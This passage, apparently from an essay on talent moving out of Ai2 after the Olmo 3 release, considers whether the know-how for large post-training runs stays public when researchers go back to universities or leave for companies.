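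On the other reading, the skill spreads and some of it stays public. Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna all kept their professorships at the University of Washington. The Olmo 3 report lists university affiliations for about a third of its authors, who came from eight universities and institutes. One of them, Akari Asai, is now on the faculty at Carnegie Mellon and won a research fellowship in October 2026 (Kohlhaas, 2026, *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows*). People also return to Ai2. Farhadi joined in 2015, left for Apple when it bought the company he had co-founded, and came back in 2023 to run the institute during its most productive years. Ai2 had also lost a chief executive in 2022, before it released any Olmo model.

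A professor who also works for Microsoft can teach students everything about Olmo 3, but presumably not what she learns at Microsoft. When researchers move to companies, public knowledge of older methods is therefore preserved much better than public knowledge of current ones. Many universities already have people who can run careful ablations on a small model, and a regulator could hire people with that skill. Far fewer people have organised dozens of colleagues around one large post-training run and then explained it in public, and several who had done so at Ai2 left within four months.
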